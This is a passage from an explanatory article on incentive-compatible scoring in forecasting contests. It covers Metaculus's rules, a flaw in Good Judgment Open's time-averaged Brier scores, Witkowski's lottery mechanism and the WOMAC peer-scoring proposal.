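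Metaculus describes the rule as "essentially proper" for a tournament with enough independent questions. Squaring the total rewards gambling, because the expected square of a total with mean $M$ and variance $V$ is $M^2+V$. But with $n$ independent questions, $M^2$ grows in proportion to $n^2$, while $V$ grows only in proportion to $n$. For a forecaster who averages +10 per question with a standard deviation of 50, variance accounts for about 45% of the expected squared total over 30 questions and about 8% over 300. In the longer tournament, a gamble that lowers her average score is rarely worthwhile.

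The argument is weaker for forecasters at the top and bottom of the table. A forecaster who expects a negative total wins money only if she is lucky, so gambling can raise her expected winnings however many questions there are. A forecaster who expects more than a quarter of the pool does better to reduce her variance, if the others' totals are fixed, because a gain in her total adds less to her share than an equal loss takes away. Both incentives are weaker than under a single first prize. The argument also depends on the questions being fairly independent, since 300 questions about the same recession are more like a handful. Metaculus gives highly correlated questions less weight for this reason.

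### Other criticisms from 2021

Sempere and Lawsen found a more serious flaw on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, and on other sites that used the same software. These sites averaged a forecaster's daily Brier scores over the time a question was open, and a question closed early if the event happened.

Suppose a forecaster's score on a question is averaged over the time the question is open, and an event has a 10% chance of happening within two weeks. If it happens, the question closes and her forecast for those two weeks makes up her whole score. Otherwise the question stays open for a year, and the same forecast makes up only 2/52 of her score. "Yes" therefore gets 26 times the weight of "no", which changes the odds from 1:9 to 26:9, so she gets the best expected score by reporting 74% instead of 10%. Numerical questions that can resolve early have the same problem.

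The solution is to divide a question's total score by its scheduled length, even if it resolves early. Metaculus does this by giving everyone a score of zero from the early resolution to the planned closing date. Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it already knew about the flaw and that its in-house platform for its best forecasters used a proper rule.

They also argued that contests discourage forecasters from sharing what they know. Nine of the top ten forecasters on Metaculus had commented on 21% or fewer of the questions they forecast. Metaculus has since introduced medals for comments that other users upvote. But its prizes now depend on peer scores, so a forecaster who helps others improve still lowers her own expected winnings.

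### Contests designed to reward honesty

An organizer willing to pay every forecaster can offer each a fixed fee plus a fixed amount per peer point. Peer scores add up to zero, so the total cost is known in advance. Each forecaster maximizes her expected pay by reporting honestly. The fee must cover the worst possible score, or some forecasters could owe money.

Witkowski and colleagues turn this idea into a contest with one prize. They first prove that no contest that picks its winner without randomness can make honesty strictly the best policy for every belief. Their alternative is a lottery. If $n$ forecasters have penalties $S_i$ between 0 and 1, forecaster $i$ wins with probability

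$$\frac1n+\frac1n\left(\text{average penalty of the others}-S_i\right).$$

If three forecasters have penalties of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, their chances of winning are 43%, 38% and 18%. Each forecaster's chance rises linearly as her penalty falls, so the report with the lowest expected penalty also gives her the best chance of winning.

However, the worst of the three still wins almost a fifth of the time. For contests with many questions, Witkowski and colleagues propose running one lottery per question and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. This gives forecasters an incentive to report what they believe if they regard the questions as independent, and the best forecaster becomes almost certain to win as the number of questions grows.

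Both versions need a bounded penalty, so neither can use the logarithmic score. For a quantity such as cargo, the organiser can divide the absolute error by the width of a preset range, but an unnecessarily wide range makes it harder to tell good forecasters from bad ones.

Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOMAC*, know of no significant competition that has used these lotteries, which they attribute partly to organisers disliking random winners. The lotteries also need many more questions. The number needed to find the best of $n$ forecasters grows like $n\log n$, compared with $\log n$ for an ordinary contest with honest entrants. For 100 forecasters, that is roughly 100 times as many questions, ignoring constants.

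Their own proposal scores each forecaster, without a lottery, against a combination of the other forecasters' predictions. The organiser builds this combination after the event, giving weight to those who proved accurate. This reduces the effect of luck on the scores. If an unforeseeable strike elsewhere makes the port's cargo jump, a forecaster with a sensible estimate loses less than she would if the organiser compared it with the actual tonnage.

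On real forecasting data, this method predicted performance on new questions better than the standard ranking did. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty can be an equilibrium when the organiser scores forecasts against the noiseless truth, but they don't prove this for the method itself. The method could also undervalue a forecaster who was the only one to expect the strike, because the combined forecast used to score her leaves out her own.
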